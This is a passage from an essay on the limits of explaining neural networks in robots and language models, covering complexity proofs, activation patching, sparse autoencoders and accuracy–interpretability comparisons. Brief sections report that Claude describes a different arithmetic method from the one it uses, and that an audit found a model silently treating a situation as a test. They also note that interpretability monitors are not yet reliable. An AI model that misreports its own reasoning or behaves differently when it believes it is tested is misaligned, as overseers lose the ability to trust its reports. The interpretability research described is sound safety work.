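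This limit applies equally to a robot's controller, and software updates make it worse. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that had all learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest circuit that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer who has found the circuit behind a robot's braking would therefore have to look for it again after retraining, even if the robot brakes exactly as before.

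### How long an answer takes to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. All inputs and outputs were yes or no. "Fast" below means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
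|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these input values enough to guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these values fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For every entry other than "fast", no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

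Questions about a network's behaviour are hard to answer because networks can encode any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) turns a yes (1) into a no (0), and one that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) gives a yes only if both inputs are yes. Any formula can be built by combining enough of these units. Asking whether a dark floor guarantees braking then amounts to asking whether any combination of the other inputs makes a formula false. If there are 60 other yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations to rule out. To find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees braking, we would also have to search through possible sets and check each one in this way.

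The table only partly matches which models people find easy to read. Finding the smallest guarantee is hard even for a decision tree, which most people consider easy to understand. Counting is as hard for a linear model as for a network, although a good approximation can be computed quickly for the linear model. Barceló and colleagues say that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability.

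*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that the search remains hard for networks even if the chosen values only have to make the decision probable rather than guarantee it.

Searching inside the network is no easier. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a small circuit that reproduces one decision is NP-complete, and that finding one that works for all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The search remains hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest. Their earlier *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* responded to the popular hope that complete access to a network's internals would make the search easier.

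Adolfi and colleagues also found that it is easier to look for any circuit that reproduces the decision, along with one unit it cannot do without, than to look for the smallest circuit. We can list the units and test circuits made from the start of the list. The whole list works and an empty one does not, so we can keep halving the gap between a length that works and a length that fails until they differ by one unit. Removing that unit breaks the circuit. For a network with a million units, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit may include many units that do nothing useful, but an engineer learns one place where an intervention breaks it.

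Another option is to build the network so that explanations are easy to compute. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each input and adds up the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the number of checks needed to find the smallest guarantee for these models grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If each small network can take even a few inputs, the problem becomes as hard as for a general network. This is a serious restriction for a robot, because whether a cup is within reach depends on the positions of the cup and the arm together.

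These worst-case results all show that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast on every network. But the proofs use networks built to encode logic problems, and training might never produce anything like them. Similarly, programs that solve NP-complete logic problems often work well on practical cases because those cases are unlike the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods for finding circuits give inconsistent and often unfaithful results.

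Experiments by Hadad and colleagues on small networks show that finding circuits with a guarantee takes much longer than finding them without one. They used a verifier, a program that proves facts about a network over a continuous range of inputs, to find circuits whose output stays close to the network's throughout a small neighbourhood. On TaxiNet, a set of runway images for guiding taxiing aircraft, the verified circuits took 180 seconds each on average. A standard method that checks only sample inputs took 0.01 seconds, but only 9.5% of its circuits stayed close to the network's output across the neighbourhood. On three other image datasets, the verified circuits took between 10 and 50 minutes, and 19–47% of the standard method's circuits stayed close.

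A robot that issues 20 commands a second issues 3,600 in three minutes, so a bystander who waited that long for a verified explanation would get it 3,600 commands late. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest networks, such as VLAs, even with more time.

### What the closed loop adds

A robot runs its network repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. Suppose we explain a controller with a readable stand-in, such as a decision tree trained to imitate it, and the two disagree on 1% of steps. If the disagreements are independent, the stand-in has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of matching the controller throughout a 300-step rollout. To match 95% of rollouts, it could disagree on only about one step in 5,850.

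Independence is a strong assumption. If the stand-in is wrong only about dark mats, its errors will cluster in the few rollouts that include one, and it may match all the others. A mismatch can also be harmless, for example if the stand-in starts a turn a fraction of a second late.

A more serious problem, which the calculation leaves out, is that once the stand-in has chosen a different action, it may reach a situation that the original controller would never have reached and in which nobody has checked the stand-in. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for machines that learn by imitation. Suppose an imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations its teacher encounters, and the task has *T* steps. In the worst case, a mistake spoils its own step and every later one. A mistake at the first step then spoils *T* steps, one at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on, for an expected total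 of at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound is the looser ε*T*², which quadruples when the task doubles in length. With 300 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, their bound is 9 spoiled steps, compared with 0.03 if each mistake spoiled only its own step.

This applies when we use the stand-in to predict what the robot will do. If we only use it to explain a recording of what the robot did, the original controller's actions led to every situation in the recording, so a 1% error rate means about three wrong explanations in 300. The closed loop therefore makes prediction much harder but has little effect on the quality of local explanations given afterwards.

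Better training can also improve forecasts. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the imitator act, recording what the teacher would have done in the resulting situations, and training the imitator on those records. If a single mistake has only limited consequences, the bound then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². A human teacher soon tires of this, but here the teacher is a network, which we can run on as many situations as we like.

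How close a robot comes to the worst case depends on its body and surroundings. If feedback shrinks any deviation by 10% at each step, errors of up to a millimetre per step never add up to more than a centimetre. If the deviation grows by 10% per step, as it might for a robot balancing a pole, an initial error would in theory be multiplied by more than two trillion over 300 steps, though in practice the pole would fall before then. The same stand-in could therefore give good forecasts for one robot and useless ones for another.

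For safety, people often want to know whether the robot can ever reach a bad state, such as contact with a person. This reachability question is simpler than predicting the robot's exact path. But even for a single pass through a network, deciding whether any permitted input can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that this holds for very simple networks. A 300-step rollout chains together 300 copies of the network, with a model of the physics between consecutive copies.

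With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become impossible to solve. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a network that feeds its output back into itself can carry out any computation, given unlimited precision. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so none can decide for every such loop whether it will ever reach a given state. A controller without memory doesn't have this limit on its own, but a closed loop can add it, because the positions of the robot and the objects around it carry information from one step to the next. A digital model with finite precision has finitely many states, so the limit disappears in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check one by one.

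Engineers get around this by using methods that never wrongly call a robot safe but are sometimes inconclusive. They can calculate a region guaranteed to contain every state the robot could reach. If the region stays clear of the person, the robot is safe. If it does not, the robot may still be safe, because each step of the calculation adds some slack, which can make the region much larger than necessary.

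They can avoid following the steps if they find a set of states that the robot never leaves once inside. To prove that it never leaves, they only have to check a single step from each state in the set. The delivery cart stuck on its mat is an easy case because checking one step proves that it will stay there until someone moves it or the mat.

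## Experiments that check explanations against the network

The proofs cover whole classes of networks, including many that nobody would train. Experiments on trained networks can show how often explanations fail in practice. They can also show whether better methods reduce the failures, which helps distinguish what nobody has explained yet from what nobody can explain.

### Unstable scores

*When neuro-robots go wrong*, by Khan and Olds, relies on earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues (2020) used four methods to explain how a network recognizes a matchstick. They got twelve explanations by changing a single setting. Amparore and colleagues (2021) found that LIME and SHAP also sometimes gave different explanations of the same input.

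Khan and Olds attribute some of this to chance. LIME tries random variations of an input, so two runs try different ones. Using more computing to take four times as many samples roughly halves this kind of noise.

Such an experiment doesn't help when the explanation depends on a setting. Suppose the delivery cart is on a pale floor, 1.2 metres from a box, and LIME varies the distance to see how the braking score changes. If it varies the distance by at most 10 centimetres, the box never comes within the one-metre braking range, so LIME gives distance a weight of zero. If it varies the distance by up to a metre, the straight line that best fits the results falls by about 0.35 for each metre further from the box. Both results are right, because only a larger move can change the braking score here. But someone who sees only LIME's result doesn't know what range of distances it covers.

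The problem gets worse when the cart moves. With the narrow setting, LIME's explanation starts to change when the cart is 1.1 metres from the box, but the cart's behaviour does not change until it is one metre away. Between those distances, a bystander who read a new explanation at every step would see the reasons change while the behaviour stayed the same.

These results reveal faults in the methods. They don't show that the network has no explanation, since it computed the same output every time. Reporting the setting along with the score would fix part of the problem, but the score still wouldn't be a reliable guide to how the network reacts to small changes. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out such reliability for SHAP in general.

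### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can be stable and still have little to do with what the network learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and compared the heat maps that attribution methods produced before and after. The maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. Maps of the plain gradient did change, so the test separated better methods from worse ones.

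*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested. Testing 10,000 places, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, should produce about ten false alarms.

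According to the paper, attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a margin of error and a comparison with an alternative, such as an untrained network.

### Activation patching

One way to avoid being fooled by a plausible picture is to change something inside the network and see what happens. Activation patching, the method Yavuz used, does this. To find out why the cart brakes on a dark mat, we could proceed as follows:

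1. Run the network on the mat in an empty corridor and save its activations. The distance unit gives 0, the floor unit gives 0.1, and the score is 0.5, so the cart brakes.
2. Run it on a pale floor in the same corridor. Both units give 0, and the cart drives on.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the floor unit's value with the saved 0.1.
4. Compare the outputs. The score rises from 0 to 0.5, and the cart brakes on a pale floor.

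Copying the distance unit's value instead changes nothing, so the floor unit causes the difference between these two runs. Comparing a box with an empty corridor would have picked out the distance unit.

Patching one unit at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. When the cart is on the mat and half a metre from a box, it still brakes if we replace either unit's value with a 0 copied from another run, so neither unit seems to matter. If we replace both values, it drives on. A network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs, so nobody can test them all this way.

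In a robot, the effect of a patch also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the cart is stuck on the mat and we hold the floor unit at 0 for one second, long enough for the cart to roll half a metre. If the edge of the mat is 30 centimetres ahead, the cart rolls off and keeps going after the patch ends. If the edge is two metres ahead, the cart stops again. The patch changes the movement command in the same way both times, but frees the cart only the first time. So even an investigator with a recording needs a simulator or the real corridor to find out what would have happened after a different command.

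### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows which activations matter but not what they mean. We know what the cart's floor unit responds to because its formula contains the brightness of the floor. But researchers who looked at single neurons in trained networks often found that the same neuron responded to several apparently unrelated things.

A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three features if "mat" has the pattern (1, 0), "box" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "person" has (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their patterns add up.

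A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. In this example, the encoder compares the activations with each pattern by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, then replaces negative totals with zero.

| In view | Activations | Active features | Rebuilt activations |
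|---|---|---|---|
| Mat | (1, 0) | mat 1 | (1, 0) |
| Box | (−0.5, 0.87) | box 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Mat and box | (0.5, 0.87) | mat 0.5, box 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Mat, box and person | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) |

This SAE is exact when one thing is in view. With two, it finds the right features but at half strength. With all three, the patterns cancel, so both the network and the SAE represent the scene the same way as an empty corridor. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is why SAEs are designed to produce sparse lists.

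A real SAE has to learn the patterns. It starts with random weights, and training adjusts them so that the rebuilt activations are close to the originals while few features are active. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on feature activity, while TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The learned features have numbers but no names. To name one, a person or a language model reads passages that strongly activate it and writes a description. They can then test the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

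*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions, even with more training. If every dark mat the cart has crossed lay in a doorway, the SAE could learn "mat" and "doorway" as one feature. This limit comes from the data rather than the network, and someone could collect the missing data by moving a mat into an open corridor.

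### Can distributed activations mean anything?

Walid Saba, in a post for Communications of the ACM, argued that nobody can ever explain a neural network. Saba's argument has three premises:

1. There is no explanation without semantics, so a system's internal parts have to stand for something.
2. There is no semantics unless we can reverse the way the system combines its parts and get them back from the whole.
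3. Neural networks combine numbers irreversibly.

Saba illustrates the third premise with a neuron that has two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87, so the output alone isn't enough to identify which one occurred.

That is true, but someone who has the network doesn't need to work backwards from the output, because training has fixed the weights and we can record the inputs. A braking score of 0.5 could come from a box half a metre away or from a mat with a brightness of 0.1, and looking at the two units shows which. Saba thinks symbolic programs avoid this problem because they keep a map of how they combine their parts. A network's wiring and a log of its activations provide the same kind of map.

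Saba has a stronger argument, which is that a list of numbers can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Saba accepts that a group of neurons can together represent something recognisable, such as a cat's whiskers. In the table, (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of "mat" and "box". An SAE with room for a fourth feature could instead learn "mat with box" as one feature and rebuild those activations exactly with that feature alone. Sparsity favours this split, but the network may not use it.

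Experiments have shown that people can understand some of what a network's activations represent. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that Anthropic found millions of features in its language model Claude Sonnet using dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The features represented cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and pieces of programming syntax. The researchers found features for Alcatraz Island and for *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying or suppressing a feature changed Claude's responses, which showed that the features influenced the model's output and did not merely correlate with these subjects.

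But the list was incomplete. The researchers wrote that they had no estimate of how many features there were and didn't know how to tell if they had found them all. According to Axios, finding every feature might take more computing power than training the model did.

Cammarata argues that researchers can often skip SAEs and read the neurons directly. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, Cammarata examined neuron poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles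 have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that this 90% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 1.7% for GPT-2 XL in 2023, because the two figures come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata also concedes that the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what one considers a single thing. Neel Nanda objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the published examples still seem to have more than one.

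Nanda's doubt about getting a complete picture would remain even if every label were right, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something unexpected when it fires together with a neuron for socks. For example, "near object" and "dark floor" are correct labels for the cart's two units, but we can't tell from them whether the cart brakes for either hazard or only when both are present.

### Same data, different features

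If an SAE finds the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Their two SAEs had 32,768 features each and were trained on the same text in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

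Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. They ran it once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

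Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted which passages would activate it. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person could easily interpret.

How many features are shared depends on the SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% were shared, but they used smaller SAEs that penalised activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in SAEs with such a penalty, and less in larger SAEs.

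More training data also makes an SAE's features more stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were already nearly as good as the reference at rebuilding activations, the task SAEs are trained to do.

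Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow, if the best solution is unique and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose suspect that training doesn't find it, because SAE training can settle into many different solutions that are each better than similar solutions.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that change from seed to seed contribute little to rebuilding activations or predicting outputs, and that they lie in the same few small regions of activation space in each run. Similarly, two surveyors who mapped one field with differently angled grids would disagree about every coordinate but agree on where the field is.

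In an accident investigation, the conclusion "feature 4,117 caused the stop" is therefore unreliable if another SAE has no such feature. A claim about the whole region, backed by patching, would be safer. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the problem is limited to text, so an SAE trained on a robot's controller probably has it too.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights with random numbers of about the same size. Then they trained SAEs on the original and random models and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, and they measured how well each description identified the words that activated the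 feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored clearly higher than the random ones.

A random network can still have readable features because its input has structure. The word "often" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random weights usually turn it into another consistent list. An SAE can learn a feature for that list, and "fires on the word *often*" will describe the feature correctly and faithfully, but it does not show that the network learned anything.

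The usual score doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones, but Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many distinct words activated each feature. Features in deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network, freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. Fully trained SAEs did only 3–8% better than these on a test of how well five features together could identify a concept. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. Interventions like Anthropic's are better evidence, because we would not expect a feature that matches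 a concept only by chance to change the model's behaviour in the way its name suggests.

### How much of a large model researchers have explained

In 2025 Anthropic moved from listing features to tracing how they combine, using attribution graphs that each explain a single response. To make a graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, then map which features influenced which others in producing the response. They check the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

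Inc. Russia summarised some of the findings. When Claude writes poetry, it chooses rhyming words in advance and builds the line towards them. When it does arithmetic, it works out an approximate answer and an exact one in parallel, but describes a different method when asked. By default, Claude declines to answer if it lacks the information, and a feature for familiar things switches this default off. When the researchers activated that feature for something unfamiliar, Claude made up an answer.

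These detailed local explanations, tested by intervention, are much more than Khan and Olds could point to in 2023. But Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers chose those prompts, so this doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even a successful graph leaves out some of the computation, because the substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly.

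The largest interpretability teams have since turned away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons given for the change concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Misbehaviour by AI systems has also created demand for investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

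*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations directly into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or even readable text, but the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

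The change of priorities is weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible, because a team that expected to need another ten years would make the same choice as a team that had given up. A plateau would be better evidence, such as attribution graphs still failing on three quarters of prompts however much the tools improved. Paulo and Belrose found a hint of a plateau in SAEs. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others, and the curve that best fitted their data levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, some features will remain unique to one SAE no matter how many researchers train. But this would be a limit of SAEs, and it would not apply to Cammarata's approach, which reads the network's own neurons.

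## Comparisons of readable and unreadable models

Researchers use SAEs, attribution and patching to explain networks that nobody designed to be readable. An engineer could instead train a model that people can follow from the start. Khan and Olds dismiss this option in one sentence of *When neuro-robots go wrong*, writing that such models are more interpretable but less accurate. They cite one earlier article and give no figures. If they are right, engineers would have to give up some accuracy to build a robot that people can understand.

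### Three claims in one slogan

The idea of a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability goes back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) recounts that Breiman gave machine learning two goals, predicting new cases and learning how the inputs relate to the outcome. In a 2001 essay, he argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he graded some models as examples. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which combines the votes of many such trees, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

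The US defence research agency DARPA made the idea that more accurate models are harder to explain famous with a chart for its explainable AI programme. The chart places neural networks at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. It has no units on its axes and is not based on data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, drew a similar chart, described it as tentative, and warned that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

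People use the slogan for three different claims:

- Readable models are less accurate, so the best model a person can follow makes more mistakes than the best model of any kind.
- Making a given model readable costs accuracy, for example when an engineer forces most of a network's weights to zero.
- A readable summary of an unreadable model is inaccurate, meaning that it sometimes disagrees with the model.

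Rao's complexity gap theorem supports only the claim about summaries, and an unfaithful summary can still be a good rule. For example, a delivery cart that followed its summary and braked only when something was in its way would drive better than the original, which also stops unnecessarily for dark mats. Suzuki and Wang prove that no system can both do a sufficiently complex job well and have a short, complete explanation. Their result does apply to readable models, but nobody can measure which jobs are that complex.

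### Why a simple model may be nearly as good

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin advised building readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. A post hoc explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. One that matches it only most of the time may be wrong about the decision in question. In one of Rudin's examples, from criminal justice, three if–then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts.

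A few examples cannot show how often this works. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, therefore looked for conditions under which a simple, accurate model must exist, even if no one has found it yet. They start with the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a family whose error is at most *e* + ε, where *e* is the error of the family's best model and ε is a chosen tolerance. The set is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the name to Breiman, who had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

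Suppose an engineer is choosing the threshold distance at which a cart should brake, and counts multiples of 10 centimetres as simple. The best threshold for the recorded data is 1.037 metres. If every threshold from 0.98 to 1.09 metres has an error within ε of the best, the near-best set includes the simple threshold of 1 metre. Any unbroken range of at least 10 centimetres includes a multiple of 10 centimetres. But if only thresholds from 1.03 to 1.05 metres are good enough, the near-best set has no simple threshold.

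The same reasoning works for models with many adjustable numbers. If every model in the family has a simple one close by, and the set of near-best models extends far enough in every direction, that set must contain a simple model. A large but thin set could pass between the simple models, so the proofs need assumptions beyond size.

The set of near-best models is likely to be large when the outcome depends partly on chance. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends on events that haven't happened yet, which limits the accuracy of every model and leaves many of them close to the limit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model all score about the same.

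Test scores often don't distinguish between the models in the set. Suppose a neural network gets 85.0% of 1,000 test cases right and a short decision tree gets 84.6%, a difference of four cases. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one test set to another. The network's is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the tree's is almost the same.

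Because both models took the same test, we can compare them more precisely by looking only at the cases that just one of them got right. If there are 60 of these, split 32 to 28, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points, which is still twice the gap. The test gives us little reason to prefer the network, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good, since the result would also fit a true gap of almost 2 points. We would need about 15,000 test cases to reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, half the observed gap.

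### Results on tables of data

Most comparisons use tables whose columns already mean something to a person, such as age or income. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two readable and two unreadable types of model on two public policy problems. The problems were identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing and estimating house prices in King County, Washington. On general measures such as the share of correct answers, the two groups performed similarly. The unreadable models did better only on measures tied to a limited budget, such as how many students were really at risk among the quarter ranked most at risk. That difference would matter to a school that can afford to tutor only a quarter of its students.

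Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the supposedly readable models better than the unreadable ones. Participants had to predict a model's output and name the input that mattered most. They did best with the unreadable models, but the difference between the two groups of models was not statistically significant. When they saw a diagram of a decision tree, they often chose the input at the top as the most important even when it wasn't. These tasks measure whether people know what a model does, not how it works. Still, calling a model readable because it is a tree or a formula assumes that people can understand it, which may be false.

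Generalised additive models (GAMs) are the strongest readable models for tabular data. A GAM fits one curve for each input and adds up the curves' values, so a person can see from each curve what that input contributes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, it concluded that there was no strict tradeoff between performance and interpretability on tabular data, though this doesn't mean that a GAM won or tied on every dataset.

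Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that together compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better on the most common measures. Networks tended to do better with more data and inputs, although their advantage shrank over the years. Robots usually produce a lot of data from many sensors, so they are closer to the cases that favour networks.

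*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained to identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. The sample was large enough to measure very small gaps between the models. The best readable model was an explainable boosting machine, a GAM that can also include curves for selected pairs of inputs. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not, so guessing would score 0.5.

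| Model | Readable? | 39 inputs | 37 inputs | 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Neural network | No | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL (pretrained network) | No | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

With 37 inputs, the explainable boosting machine was 0.001 behind the best model, well within the margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing an earlier heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, both of which may be results of a heart attack, lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models.

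The readable model also made a fault easier to trace. With a single cutoff, the model detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see in its curves that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. By editing those curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex, they cut the average gap between the sexes across repeated runs from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Methods that did not require reading the model worked about as well, so the benefit of readability was in seeing the cause.

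Newer networks may be reopening the gap between readable and unreadable models on some tables. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and can make predictions from a new table without training on it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular kind of boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan default datasets. *TabTune* (2025) reports that the usual gain over boosted trees is 2–4 percentage points of accuracy, but that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems. Boosted trees are also hard to read, so these results do not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. But a readable model that only matches boosted trees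 would now be a few points behind the best.

Finding a good readable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with each other on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best at predicting numbers. No method ranked consistently above the others for yes-or-no predictions, so an engineer would have to try several methods. Methods designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. This is a minor drawback for a robot, because training happens before the robot has to react to anything.

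### Images and language

A readable model needs meaningful inputs. The delivery cart receives a distance and a brightness, so a rule about them is easy to follow. A camera provides the brightness of thousands of pixels, and we can't tell from any single pixel whether there is a cup on the table. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a linear model on the raw pixels gets about 40% right, while the best networks get over 99%. Chance explains little of this gap, because people can recognise most of the photographs too.

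Rudin's examples include some computer vision networks that explain an answer by showing similar parts of training images. An explanation such as "This is a sparrow because its head looks like that one" is easy to follow, but an ordinary network still computes the similarity, and nobody can read that computation.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero to make the models easier to understand. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about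 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

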